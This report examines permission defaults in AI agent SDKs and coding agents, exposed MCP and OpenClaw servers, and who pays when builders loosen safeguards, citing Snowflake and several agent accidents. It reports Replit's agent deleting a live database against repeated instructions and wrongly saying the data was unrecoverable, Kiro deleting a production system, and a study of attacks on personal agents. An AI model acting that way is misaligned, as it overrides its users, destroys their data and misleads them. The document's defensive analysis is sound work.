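Builders can also require approval for some calls but not others. In an example from OpenAI, a person has to approve an email only if its subject line contains the word "refund". This avoids most approval prompts, but the model writes the subject line, so an email titled "Your money back" would get past the check even if nobody were attacking the agent. A limit on the amount a payment tool can send would be harder to avoid, because the tool needs the amount to make the payment.

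Microsoft's framework stays safe if a builder forgets to handle approvals. When a function needs approval, the run ends with an approval request instead of a final answer, and the application has to check for that request after every run. Without that check, the agent stops halfway, which is annoying but easy to notice.

Anthropic's SDK comes with a shell and file editing built in, so Anthropic can't rely on the builder having written the tools. Its default is stricter, but the option `allowed_tools` is easy to misread. It lists the tools that need no approval, not the only tools the agent may use. According to Anthropic, if a builder allows only the file-reading tool and also sets `bypassPermissions`, the agent can still run shell commands and write files.

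Anthropic has started to warn builders about a related mistake, in which a setting approves calls before they reach the builder's own review function. The TypeScript SDK now prints a warning when bypass mode or a pre-approved tool will cause this. The warning doesn't cover approvals that come from settings files.

### Settings files the builder did not write

The Claude Agent SDK reads settings files from the user's home folder and the project folder. These files can contain permission rules and hooks, which are shell commands that run automatically at certain points in a session. An agent can therefore pick up settings from a file the builder has never opened.

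Anthropic once stopped the SDK from loading settings files by default. It made the change in version 0.1.0, along with others meant to "improve isolation and explicit configuration", according to its migration guide. An older edition of its documentation said that an agent ran "in isolation mode" unless the builder named the files to load.

Anthropic then restored the old behaviour, so the SDK now reads the same files as the command-line program. Anthropic gives no reason in the guide, but it probably wanted to save developers from having to work out why their applications ignored project instructions. Developers often try an idea in the terminal before they build an application around it, and under the isolated default, instructions that had just worked in the terminal would have had no effect in the application. Unlike Google with its cookie default, Anthropic has not brought the stricter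 setting back.

The loose default matters most when an application works on other people's files. Suppose a company's agent reviews customers' code. The SDK looks for project settings in the folder where the agent works, so a customer's code could include its own settings. Anthropic limits some of what these settings can do. For example, since version 2.1.257 of Claude Code, a project's settings file can't put a session into bypass mode.

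Anthropic still tells builders who serve several customers not to rely on the default options to keep those customers apart. It advises giving each customer a separate filesystem, passing an empty list of settings sources and switching off automatic memory. Version 0.1.0 did the second of these by default. In CISA's terms, this advice is a small hardening guide. Python versions up to 0.1.59 treated an empty list as if the option had not been set, so a builder who followed the advice exactly could still load the settings files.

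Anthropic also closed a gap in the SDK's Manual default. Before version 2.1.302, a session with no permission mode set could start in auto mode if it did not fetch certain settings from Anthropic's servers. Anthropic says this could happen when a session ran through another company's cloud or when the builder had turned off usage reporting. A builder who turned off reporting for privacy could therefore get a looser permission default without any sign that the two were connected.

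### What coding agents allow on arrival

Coding agents are finished products, so their vendors decide more than SDK vendors do. *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security* (Plaskett, 2026) compared Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex in May 2026 for the security company NCC Group. The other entries in the table come from Wang and colleagues, except Claude Code's starting mode, which comes from Anthropic.

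| Coding agent | As shipped | Ways to loosen it | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Commands can write in the project folder but have no network access; Codex asks before going further | `danger-full-access`, `--yolo` | April and May 2026 |
| Cursor editor on macOS | Commands run in a sandbox without prompts; Cursor asks before leaving the project folder or contacting an unlisted address | Full Auto-Run | May 2026 |
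| Gemini CLI | A restricted mode that asks before each action | Approving wider permissions, or writing rules | April 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | The user has to trust each folder, and Copilot asks before commands | `--allow-tool`, approval for a whole session, YOLO mode | April 2026 |
| Claude Code in the terminal | A classifier reviews most commands; the sandbox is off | `--dangerously-skip-permissions` | December 2026 (sandbox: May 2026) |

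Cursor's default seems to have changed in spring 2026. Wang and colleagues describe Cursor as editing files automatically but asking before shell commands, while Plaskett found that file edits and shell commands both ran without prompts inside the sandbox. The two sources may have looked at different versions or operating systems. If the default did change, Cursor now asks less often but also limits what a command can do. Plaskett says approval fatigue led vendors to add sandboxes.

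Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84 percent. But Anthropic left the sandbox off by default, and Windows users can't turn it on unless they run Claude Code inside Windows Subsystem for Linux. A sandbox that blocks network access also stops an agent from downloading the packages a project needs, a problem new users would probably run into within minutes.

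In Claude Code, the sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but not the other tools. All three products let the user approve actions outside the sandbox, so a tired user can still let a dangerous command through. However, users have more reason to read each prompt when there are fewer of them.

Plaskett warns that the controls can differ widely between the graphical and command-line versions of the same product. Cursor's command-line agent, for example, is a separate program with its own sandbox menu, so a user can infer little about its defaults from the editor's.

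### Four default stances

Wang and colleagues sort products by what they allow before anyone configures them. With an open default, the agent can do everything until the user adds limits. A partial default allows common actions and stops for dangerous ones, as Claude Code did when it asked before each command. A closed default blocks actions until someone allows them, as with Codex's sandbox and Copilot's trusted folders. A tiered default differs from layer to layer. For example, OpenClaw, an open-source agent, denies tools to the agent by default but allows those inside its sandbox.

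The survey's examples of the open stance do not all fit this definition. Aider fits because it ships with no sandbox, but users have to turn on the other two examples, Copilot's YOLO mode and Cursor's full Auto-Run. Copilot's command-line agent therefore appears under both open and closed. The open category mixes vendors' defaults with users' overrides, so it is hard to tell from the survey whose decision caused an accident.

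### Whether open defaults cause the accidents

Wang and colleagues claim that the open stance is "the source of every public incident" in their corpus. They name one incident, in which Replit's coding agent deleted a production database in July 2025, and cite a post on Replit's blog. Their table of default stances does not include Replit.

They also explain the incident in three ways. In the discussion of defaults, they use it to illustrate the danger of an open default. In another passage, they trace it to a sandbox configuration that gave the agent write access to production during a development task. Later, they present it as an example of permissions that widened gradually. All three explanations could be partly true, but each makes a different party responsible. An open default is the vendor's choice, a bad configuration is usually the builder's, and permissions widen because a user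 keeps approving things.

Even a complete list of incidents would not be enough to tell whether limits prevent accidents without the number of sessions that ran under each stance. If most agents ran with few limits, most accidents would involve those agents even if limits did nothing. Limits probably do help, because an agent without access to a production database can't delete it, but this follows from how access works, and the survey adds little evidence for it.

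Wang and colleagues also claim that closed systems gradually become more open as users approve more actions. They base this on product design, since products make permissions easier to widen than to narrow, and none in the survey shows users how much their permissions have expanded. The researchers did not measure how much permissions widened in real sessions.

Their own table contains exceptions. Codex users pick a sandbox mode at the start of a session, and it stays fixed until the session ends. Manus, an agent that runs in its own virtual machine in the cloud, also has fixed limits. Codex users can still approve actions that cross the boundary, even when the default is closed. Approving a single command leaves the boundary in place for the next one, but choosing "always allow" moves it permanently.

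A vendor can also narrow a permission after the user has granted it. Claude Code sets aside the broadest shell rules in auto mode (see the previous section). Anthropic also makes some exceptions to rules that appear to allow everything. For example, a rule that approves all shell commands doesn't approve a command to delete the user's home folder.

### What the survey missed about classifiers

In April 2026 Wang and colleagues wrote that no deployed system trusted a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. They also found no product that used "intent anchoring", in which the system checks an agent's actions against the user's request without asking the user to do anything. Five academic papers had proposed it.

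This was already out of date when they finished. Claude Code's auto mode closely fits their description because its classifier blocks actions that go beyond what the user asked for. Some customers already had auto mode in March, and it has since become the default. Claude Code still applies the user's own prohibitions first, but no person looks at most of the commands.

In their survey, Wang and colleagues took the absence of such products as evidence that vendors, after long experience, had independently concluded that people were more reliable judges than models. That argument has lost most of its force now that a large vendor has moved the other way. They also argue that some requests are ambiguous in ways no model can resolve, because the missing information is in the user's head. This argument has held up better, since Anthropic's classifier has mostly failed in this way, by misjudging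 whether the user had consented.

### Loose settings in public code

Few vendors publish how often people change permission settings. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code show that loosening them is common, but the figures are self-reported and cover only one product.

Developers often keep an agent's settings in the same repository as the code, so researchers can count some of the changes. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) suggests using these settings files to compare projects that give agents a lot of autonomy with projects that supervise them closely.

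In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) scanned 2,660 public GitHub repositories with a working agent setup, meaning at least two kinds of component, such as instructions, settings or tool connections. They also scanned 511 collections of skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people download to teach an agent a task.

| Finding | Repositories with a working setup | Share of all 2,660 | Share of those with the relevant component |
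|---|---|---|---|
| Settings that approve very broad commands | 67 | 2.5% | 12.6% |
| Skills that approve broad use of tools | 101 | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| Tool servers with no fixed version | 260 | 9.8% | 24.5% |

The first row comes closest to an independent override rate. It counts settings that let the agent run any shell command, or any command that starts with a program such as Python. Most repositories in the sample had no settings file, so the 12.6 percent is more informative than the 2.5 percent. The 12.6 percent probably still understates the rate among people who wrote approval rules, because some of the 533 repositories in the denominator had settings files or hooks but no such rules.

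The figure also leaves out overrides that never reach a public repository. Developers who loosen permissions for all their projects do so in a file in their home folder, and though some publish these files in dotfiles repositories, most presumably don't. The scanner also ignored some build tools and Git commands that can run code. On the other hand, some of the 67 setups may belong to agents that run inside a disposable container, where a broad approval does little harm. Kapner and colleagues looked only at the files, so they could not tell which ones did.

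Their sample isn't representative either. They found repositories partly through lists and labels that advertise agent tools, so the developers are probably more enthusiastic about agents than most. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) uses a broader sample of 10,008 repositories across four popularity bands, containing 6,145 agent configuration files. Counting broad approvals in a sample like that would show whether popular projects are more careful, which matters because other people copy them.

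The skills in the second row spread loose settings from one person to another. A skill's author can list tools that the agent may use without approval while the skill runs. In Claude Code, the permission lasts until the user's next message, and the user's own rules against particular commands still apply. But the person who installs the skill may never have read the list. Nineteen of the 511 collections contained such a broad approval. Loose settings spread the same way with MongoDB, when people copied container images that made the database listen on every network.

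The third row concerns package versions rather than approval, but it helps explain the others. Many setups start a tool server with a command that names a software package but no version, so a later installation can run different code from what the builder tried. This was about twice as common as broad command approvals, counting each problem only in repositories that could have had it. A builder has to decide to approve all Python commands but can leave out the version without making a decision, and the agent works with or without one. This difference fits the pattern in the pension studies.

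### One command that was safer than it looked

Kapner and colleagues first counted 83 repositories with broad command approvals, then removed 16 because their scanner had misclassified rules that approve all `find` commands. `find` searches for files but can also run another program on every file it finds, so the scanner treated these rules as permission to run anything. Claude Code, however, doesn't let such a rule approve the forms of `find` that run programs or delete files.

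The researchers had checked the scanner with a second, separately written program, but it made the same mistake. As a result, they overstated the breadth of nearly a fifth of the overrides they first reported. The builders who wrote those overrides got safer rules than they had written. Nobody can work out what an agent may do from its settings file alone, because that also depends on the product and its version. A builder who moves the same rules to another agent may get less protection.

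### Official examples that skip approval

The two vendor tutorials described in Section 1 approve tool calls in advance, and more specialised documentation does the same. OpenAI's guide to human approval covers tool servers that OpenAI connects to on the builder's behalf. For servers the builder trusts, it recommends setting approval to "never" and points to a sample program called "simple". Another sample shows how to ask a person for approval.

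The advice is sound for a trusted server, but a beginner is more likely to open the simple example first. Someone who copies only the code won't see the word "trusted", which is in the guide.

Anthropic has a similar problem on the page that builders consult when the SDK refuses a call. Anthropic tells them there to add rules for the calls they need or to start in auto mode, and then gives code for auto mode. Auto mode is much safer than bypass mode, so the problem is mild. Still, a builder who needs the agent to run one test command would be better off with a rule for that command, but will find it easier to copy the line that sends every command to the classifier.

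No one seems to have measured how many builders start from such examples or keep the settings in them. Researchers could search public code for distinctive lines from official tutorials and check which copies still have approval switched off.

### What the word "dangerous" does

Vendors often put a warning in the name of an override. Claude Code's flag for bypass mode is `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, and Codex calls its least restricted sandbox mode `danger-full-access`. The TypeScript version of Anthropic's SDK requires builders to turn on `allowDangerouslySkipPermissions` from the start if they want to switch to bypass mode later.

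The name may put some people off, but no experiment compares the same flag under two names. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions were starting in bypass mode in August 2026, which suggests that the effect is limited. With a milder name, the share might have been higher, or it might have been about the same, because people who have decided to get rid of the prompts look up the command and paste it. Codex also has a shorter name for skipping its checks, `--yolo`, which makes the risk sound like fun.

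Research on browser warnings gives a reason to doubt that a flag's wording will deter users, since Google's redesigned certificate warning succeeded through its layout, not its text. The equivalent for an override would be a condition that the user has to meet. Claude Code has such a condition on Linux and macOS, where it won't start in bypass mode with full administrator rights unless it detects a sandbox. This blocks the worst combination whether or not the user has read the flag's name.

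Some of Anthropic's other design choices weaken the warning. A user can start Claude Code with a flag that makes bypass mode available without turning it on. The user reads the word "dangerously" once, before the session starts, and can turn on bypass mode later by pressing Shift+Tab. They may also pass through it on the way to auto mode. In a session started with this flag, the option to approve a plan and start work also switches to bypass mode. Its label says so in capital letters, but it is the quickest way to continue the task.

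Alarming names also mark only some of the risky settings. The rule `Bash(python:*)` approves every Python command, which gives an agent most of what bypass mode does, but it doesn't look dangerous. A code reviewer will notice `allowDangerouslySkipPermissions` and may well overlook the rule.

The best argument for the names is probably that they are easy to search for, so a company can scan its code for them and forbid them or ask for an explanation. This helps the people around the builder more than it changes the builder's mind.

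The names also help the vendor. Plaskett leaves the permission-skipping modes of Claude Code and Codex out of his vulnerability analysis because the vendors have documented the danger and "this risk works as intended". That is a sensible rule for a security researcher, who wants to find flaws that the vendor should fix. It also shows how a warning in a name makes an accident count as the user's choice instead of the vendor's fault. Although the user who typed the flag accepted some risk, customers whose data the agent can reach did not agree to it.

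## Agent servers exposed on the internet

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server is a program that offers tools, such as a database search or a shell, to any agent that connects to it. The agent requests a list of the tools, picks one and sends its inputs. The server then runs the tool and returns the result.

An open agent server can expose data, as open MongoDB servers did, and may also let strangers take actions such as running commands on the machine or sending messages from its owner's account.

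MCP supports logins but does not require them. Many MCP servers run on the user's machine, where the agent starts them and exchanges data with them directly, so nobody can connect from outside. Others run on hosting platforms such as Vercel, Railway or Hugging Face Spaces. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) points out that these platforms give each project a public web address and leave it to the developer to add a login. A default that accepts only local connections can't protect these servers, because the platform has to pass connections through to them.

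### Counting open MCP servers

Security companies began publishing counts of exposed MCP servers in 2025. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* describes how Knostic searched Shodan with its own scripts and then checked a sample by hand. Anvilogic's *No Auth, No Control* (2025) summarised the results that August. For *MCP Security*, TrendAI looked for servers with neither a login nor encryption. SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025) reports a count by Bitsight, which rates cyber risk. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* uses the company's own scans of the whole internet. Padilla, an independent researcher, gathered addresses from eleven sources, including Shodan and public directories of MCP servers, and tested many of the servers.

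| Date | Source | What the figure covers | MCP servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undated | TrendAI | No client login and no encryption | 492 |
| By August 2025 | Goldberg | Exposed; all 119 checked by hand listed their tools without a login | 1,862 |
| December 2025 | Bitsight, in SiliconANGLE | No authorisation | about 1,000 |
| 28 April 2026 | Censys | Reachable from the internet, on 8,758 addresses | 12,520 |
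| July 2026 | Padilla | Confirmed; 91.8% of the 414 tested lacked OAuth | 640 |

As with MongoDB, the totals do not show a trend. Censys had been collecting data for only four days when it counted 12,520, and by 6 May its total had passed 21,000. Most of that increase probably came from Censys finding servers that were already online.

The counts also do not show how many servers a stranger could misuse. Censys read the lists of tools but never ran any, and a server may publish its list but require a login to run the tools. Some servers don't need a login, such as the 262 copies of a news extractor and 69 weather servers that Censys found. Padilla's 91.8 percent refers to OAuth, the login method described in the protocol, so it may include servers that check an ordinary key instead.

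Some exposed servers offer dangerous tools. Censys sorted servers by the names of their tools and found 1,056 that offered direct database queries and 687 that offered control of the system, such as running commands or managing processes. About 90 had a tool with a name like `run_command`. One server, apparently on somebody's laptop, offered a full shell and access to the clipboard. Some of the servers Bitsight found could manage clusters of cloud machines, open customer records or send WhatsApp messages in bulk, according to SC Media's *Unprotected MCP servers on the rise, report finds*.

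The 687 system-control servers are about 5 percent of the total, and some may be bait that researchers set up for attackers. Censys suspected this of a server whose settings seemed to hold a company's production keys. Padilla also gives the number 687, but for tools that run shell commands on his 640 servers. That would be more than one per server, which is hard to reconcile with Censys's figures, so he may have copied the number by mistake.

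Padilla tested 414 servers and found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report, including some that let a stranger alter database queries. These are programming faults, but a login would have kept strangers from reaching them. He also found that 193 of 464 servers had disappeared three days later, which he takes as a sign that developers publish servers without a security review. Many may have been weekend experiments, which would give attackers less time but also make it hard to find an owner to warn.

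### What OpenClaw listened on

OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot, then Moltbot) is an open-source personal agent that runs continuously on the user's machine. It can read files, run commands and answer through chat apps. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) dates its first code to 24 November 2025. By May 2026 it had over 366,000 stars on GitHub. Messages and control commands reach the agent through its gateway, a server that uses port 18789 by default.

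Sources disagree about the gateway's original default. ClawDocs' *Security Hardening*, a page on an unofficial site, attributes more than 40,000 exposed installations to an old default of 0.0.0.0. This conflicts with the project's own documentation. OpenClaw's *Gateway CLI* (2026), dated 12 January, describes a safeguard that already stopped the gateway from listening beyond localhost without a login. An advisory from the code-hosting company GitLab, covering versions up to 2026.2.9, also gives localhost as the default.

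The default address was therefore probably safe on an ordinary computer. The login default was weaker, because the gateway did not require a login for connections from the same machine. Builders often put a reverse proxy, a program that receives outside connections and passes them on, in front of a server. ClawDocs' *Known Vulnerabilities* explains that the gateway then treated every visitor as local and let them all in. A builder who kept the localhost address, as advised, could still have exposed the agent to the internet.

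Others let the gateway accept connections from beyond localhost because outside services had to reach it. Documentation for Kunpeng, Huawei's server platform, tells users to restrict the gateway to localhost but warns that WhatsApp, WeChat and similar services will then stop working, because they have to push messages to the server. E2B, which hosts sandboxes for agents, tells users to start the gateway with `--bind lan`, which binds it to 0.0.0.0, because E2B's service cannot connect otherwise. Its instructions still require a login.

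### How many people exposed it

An unofficial page, *Security Risk*, mentions reports of over 1,000 exposed OpenClaw instances in late January 2026. According to ClawDocs, Censys found 21,639 on 31 January and the security rating firm SecurityScorecard found 40,214 on 2 February. The number is unlikely to have nearly doubled in two days, so the firms probably searched differently. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) reports that SecurityScorecard blamed the exposure on badly configured access and known software flaws.

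*Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* gives a lower count of 17,470 exposed instances and describes where they were running. It found 98.6 percent on cloud or hosting networks, which suggests that people had deliberately installed OpenClaw on a server. Fewer than half used the default port. The default address would have protected someone trying the agent on a laptop, but most of the exposed installations were not laptop trials.

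Scans also detect gateways that require a login, so an exposed gateway is not always open. Where the login failed, the consequences were worse than with a database. According to ClawDocs, an attacker could read the owner's files, email and WhatsApp conversations, extract keys, and run any command. People who had written to the owner could also lose their privacy because of a setting they didn't know about.

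### What the project changed

On 30 January 2026, OpenClaw (2026) released version 2026.1.29, which removed the gateway's no-login mode and required a token or password by default. The release notes list this as a breaking change. The project also removed the "off" choice from the setup questions and added a warning for gateways exposed without a login.

The current setup generates a token for each installation, even one that listens only on localhost, so users don't have to invent a password. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, the gateway will not start on an address beyond localhost without a login. It also rejects placeholder tokens from published examples, which the British password rules would not cover.

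OpenClaw no longer bans running without a login, but it still requires one by default. Its *Configuration* again lists a no-login mode for trusted setups on localhost. The setup questions deliberately do not offer this mode, so a user has to find it and choose it.

The project has retired one override, a flag added in the January release that let the gateway's web page skip a check on which device was connecting. The flag, now named `dangerouslyDisableDeviceAuth`, no longer has any effect. Before retiring it, the project made the check work on unencrypted pages too, which presumably removed the main reason to skip it. Vendors usually keep an override and try to discourage its use with a warning.

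The gateway's default address in containers is unclear. *Network exposure* gives it as 0.0.0.0 when the gateway detects that it is inside a container, but *Configuration* gives it as localhost and has users change it to a wider address themselves. The pages may describe different versions. Either way, the gateway requires a login on the wider address, unlike the official MongoDB image, which has no password until the builder sets one.

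OpenClaw depends heavily on its login for security. It treats anyone with the shared token as a full operator, and the gateway's web page includes a terminal that is on by default.

### Why safe operation takes an expert

Pirch and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker can send messages to an agent or get its user to install a malicious add-on. They installed OpenClaw and three similar agents in virtual machines with the recommended settings and tried 16 attacks on each. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

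| Agent | How it differs | Attacks that succeeded, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | The original, with the most features | 16 |
| NemoClaw | Runs OpenClaw inside a container with network limits | 11 |
| IronClaw | A rewrite that puts security first | 7 (4 did not apply) |
| Nanobot | A deliberately small program | 7 (1 did not apply) |

OpenClaw has no sandbox by default, and all five attacks that a sandbox should stop succeeded against it. They included overwriting the agent's own program and collecting stored credentials. The same five failed against Nanobot, but only because the researchers had switched on its sandbox, as its documentation recommends. The sandbox is off by default because it works only on Linux, and Nanobot would probably have done worse without it.

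Pirch and colleagues acknowledge that cautious users could choose stricter settings, but argue that this takes "detailed expert knowledge" that an average user cannot be expected to have. This is a judgment, since they did not test stricter settings or watch users try to configure them, but OpenClaw's instructions support it. A user who puts the gateway behind a reverse proxy has to list the proxy's address and make sure the proxy overwrites certain headers (labels attached to each web request) instead of adding to them. A user who runs the gateway in Docker has to write firewall rules in a particular place, because Docker's connections can bypass ordinary firewall rules.

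The available settings would not have protected even experts. All four agents let one user extract another user's conversations, and the researchers found no protection against this in any of them. They did not study attacks on the web management page, so their results describe what an attacker can do through the agent, not how easily a stranger can get past the gateway's login.

### Protecting local servers from web pages

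The protocol's specification requires servers to check browser requests, because a localhost address alone does not keep out malicious websites. Each request includes the name of the server the browser was trying to contact and usually the name of the website that made the request. The server compares these with a short list of permitted names and refuses requests that don't match.

The official kits for building MCP servers included this check but left it off by default. A builder who followed the quick start got a localhost address and could reasonably have assumed this was enough. After security advisories about this default, the maintainers turned the check on for servers that use the kits' standard localhost setup. Builders who assemble the web server themselves still have to add it.

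The check puts little burden on builders because the names that legitimate requests to a localhost server will use are known in advance, so the kit can fill in the list without a prompt. OpenClaw made a related change in its January release, when its gateway began to treat a localhost connection that names some other host as remote. The kits' maintainers had no excuse comparable to the one MongoDB had with its replica sets, where the safer default broke customers' systems.

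### Ray and authentication by design

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads AI computing over many machines. It runs programs that users submit, and it did not require a login to submit them, so anyone who could reach the part that accepts programs could run code on the cluster. When researchers reported this as a vulnerability, Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed it. Anyscale said that Ray is meant to run the code it receives, and that the documentation told users to keep clusters on a network that only trusted people could reach.

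Researchers later reported that attackers had broken into many exposed clusters and used them to mine cryptocurrency. They argued that a warning in the documentation did not protect users. They also argued that the dispute did harm, because some security scanners did not alert customers to a flaw the developer did not accept.

A login would have stopped most of the strangers who were reaching exposed Ray clusters. Anyscale was right that it would not have made Ray safe for untrusted users, since anybody with the password could still run anything, but untrusted colleagues were not the problem at these clusters. In 2015, MongoDB had taken much the same position as Anyscale. Ray's developers eventually added a token login, but made it optional, so it does not protect builders who never read about it.

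### Five years and ten weeks

MongoDB took more than five years after the first complaints to make its server listen only on localhost by default. OpenClaw made a login compulsory 67 days after its first code, and apparently within days of the first reports of exposed gateways. The change was easier for OpenClaw because the project was new, so it had few old installations to break, and it published three versions in the four days from 30 January. Setup also generated a token, so the stricter default made little extra work for most users.

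The damage also came faster, with tens of thousands of people putting OpenClaw on the internet within ten weeks of its first code. The correction came quickly, but most of the exposure that researchers counted in early February had already begun, and the new default applied only to people who updated.

Anthropic published MCP in November 2024, and the protocol still did not require a login at the end of April 2026. No single vendor can fix this with a release, as OpenClaw's developers could, because thousands of separate developers make MCP servers.

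## Who pays when a builder loosens a default

A builder who removes a restriction benefits immediately, because the agent stops asking and more tasks get finished. If something then goes wrong, other people may pay for most of it. Let F be what the restriction costs the builder each month in lost time and failed tasks, p the added chance of a serious accident in a month without it, L the total loss from such an accident, and s the share of that loss the builder would bear. A builder that counts only its own money loosens the restriction when

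F > s × p × L

Suppose F is $500, p is 1 percent, L is $200,000 and s is 20 percent. The builder saves $500 a month and takes on an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.01 × $200,000, or $400, for a net gain of $100. The total expected loss is $2,000. Customers and third parties bear the other $1,600 and get none of the saving.

With these figures, the builder would keep the restriction only if it bore more than a quarter of the loss. If it bore 20 percent, it would loosen the default whenever the added risk was below 1.25 percent a month. The total expected loss exceeds the saving once the risk passes 0.25 percent, so between those two levels a builder that calculates correctly still makes a decision that costs more overall than it saves.

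Full liability would correct this only if the builder could pay and had estimated p correctly. A company with $40,000 can still pay only 20 percent of the loss, whatever a court orders. A builder who thinks the risk is 0.1 percent expects to lose only $200 a month even with full liability, and loosens the default anyway. Few builders have any data on p, because serious accidents are rare for any one builder.

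A vendor faces the same choice on a larger scale. Suppose a looser default earns it an extra $5 a month from each of 10,000 builders like the one above. The vendor gains $50,000, and the expected losses come to $20 million. If the vendor bears 0.1 percent of them, it loses $20,000 and still profits from the looser default. Its share includes revenue lost when customers leave after bad publicity, so it can rise suddenly after a widely reported accident.

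The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply, now often called the least-cost avoider. For a restriction that suits almost every builder, this is usually the vendor, who can make the change once for all of them. CISA's principle that vendors should take responsibility for their customers' security outcomes supports the same conclusion. For a restriction whose value depends on what the agent can reach, the least-cost avoider is more likely to be the builder. In practice, the parties disagree about which kind of restriction failed.

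### Snowflake and the login its customers left off

Snowflake, a cloud data company, let its customers decide whether to require multi-factor authentication (MFA) for their users. SecurityWeek reports that from 14 April 2024, criminals logged in to customers' accounts that lacked MFA, using passwords that malware had stolen from computers outside Snowflake. Some of the passwords had been stolen as early as November 2020 and still worked, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Snowflake and the security company Mandiant notified about 165 customers that they might be affected.

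Snowflake blamed "industry-wide, identity-based attacks" that used its customers' exposed credentials, in a statement quoted in *Determining the Potential Data Attack Surface and Reducing the Blast Radius* (Hines, 2024). Mandiant agreed that nobody had broken into Snowflake's own systems and traced every case it handled to a customer's stolen password.

The finding is good evidence about how the attackers got in. One customer who leaves a protection off may have been careless, but when about 165 do, the default is probably part of the reason. The inequality also helps explain their choice, since a second login step annoyed the customers' own staff every day, while much of the data at risk described other people.

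The people whose data companies kept in Snowflake were harmed first, and they had no say in how those companies logged in. *Snowflake, Data Security Breach Litigation*, the US District Court for the District of Montana's page on the combined lawsuits, puts the number of people whose personal information was allegedly stolen at over 500 million.

Two Snowflake customers were the next to pay, to settle data breach lawsuits. Advance Auto Parts agreed to pay $10 million and the retailer Neiman Marcus $3.5 million, and a judge approved both settlements in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Advance Auto, Neiman Marcus Settle Snowflake Data Breach Suits* (2025).

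A few days later the same court let a consumer class action against Snowflake continue. The ruling concerned whether the consumers had a right to sue and did not decide who was at fault, according to Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Fails to Defeat Consumer Class Action Over Data Breach* (2025). The consumers argued that MFA would have prevented the thefts if Snowflake's clients had used it. Bloomberg Government's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025) reports that parents and students in Los Angeles could also pursue claims of negligence and violation of consumer protection law.

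Cloud companies normally use the phrase "shared responsibility" to limit their own duties. Under this model, the provider secures its platform and the customer secures its accounts. The plaintiffs argue that sharing responsibility makes Snowflake jointly responsible for the data.

In December 2025 the US District Court for the District of Montana permanently dismissed the Advance Auto and Neiman Marcus plaintiffs' claims against Snowflake. Both sides had requested the dismissal (*Order Granting Joint Motion to Dismiss Claims by Advance Auto Plaintiffs*, 2025), so it didn't decide who was at fault. These plaintiffs can't seek anything more from Snowflake on those claims.

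After the thefts, Snowflake announced that it would enforce MFA, according to BeyondMachines. BTW Media lists MFA by default for human users in new accounts among the later changes, and argues that no single customer could have made these changes. MongoDB also introduced its stricter default after losses had occurred.

### Three agents that deleted things

In the Snowflake case, the customers left an open default unchanged, so nobody had loosened anything. The same is partly true of the three best-known accidents with AI agents.

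| | Replit, July 2025 | Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting involved | One database for both testing and live data | A role with broader access than expected | An access token for the whole account; an interface that deleted data immediately |
| Who had changed it | Nobody | Amazon has not identified anyone | Nobody had changed the interface; PocketOS created the token |
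| Who got the blame | Replit's chief executive accepted it | Amazon blamed user error | PocketOS blamed Cursor and Railway |
| Who bore the loss | The customer, who recovered the data | Amazon, and any customers who needed the service | PocketOS and the car rental firms that use it |
| What changed afterwards | Separate databases by default | Mandatory peer review for access to live systems | A 48-hour delay before deletion |

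Replit sells an agent that builds and runs apps for people who may not be able to program. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was testing the agent when it deleted his live database. By SaaStr's count, the database held 1,206 records on executives and more than 1,196 on companies. Lemkin had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to make changes, but those instructions did not remove its ability to write to the live database.

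SaaStr says it had never imagined that the test and live databases were the same. This favours the first of the three explanations that Wang and colleagues gave for the incident, an open default. No builder had misconfigured a sandbox, and no user had gradually widened the agent's permissions.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible" and promised Lemkin a refund, according to NDTV. The loss was small. Lemkin recovered the data himself, although the agent had told him that nobody could restore it, Fortune (2025) reports.

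Replit started separating the databases that weekend and said it would move existing apps automatically. A change to new installations alone would miss existing users, like the MongoDB customers who kept their old configuration files. According to Replit, the agent can no longer modify the live database, though it can read a copy. If a user publishes a version that would remove data, Replit warns them and waits for approval. Users are more likely to read this prompt because it appears rarely.

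In mid-December 2025, Amazon's own engineers at AWS let Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon sells, change a system. Kiro decided to delete and recreate it, and a service that shows customers their cloud costs was down for 13 hours in one region of mainland China. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* takes this account from the Financial Times, which spoke to four people familiar with the matter.

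Amazon calls the outage "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the same thing could happen with any developer tool, and that no customers contacted it about the interruption. According to Amazon, Kiro by default asks before it acts, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon hasn't explained who set those permissions, or whether the engineer turned off Kiro's questions or answered yes to them.

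Amazon's explanation may well be correct, but it protects a product Amazon sells and leaves out a good deal. According to the Financial Times, Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineer using them, and the change went through without the second person's approval that would normally be required. Amazon then made peer review mandatory, which suggests that one engineer's role was not the only problem.

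Here the vendor, the builder and the user all belonged to one company, so blaming the user did not change who bore the loss. An outside customer blamed in the same way would have had to pay.

### The car rental firms

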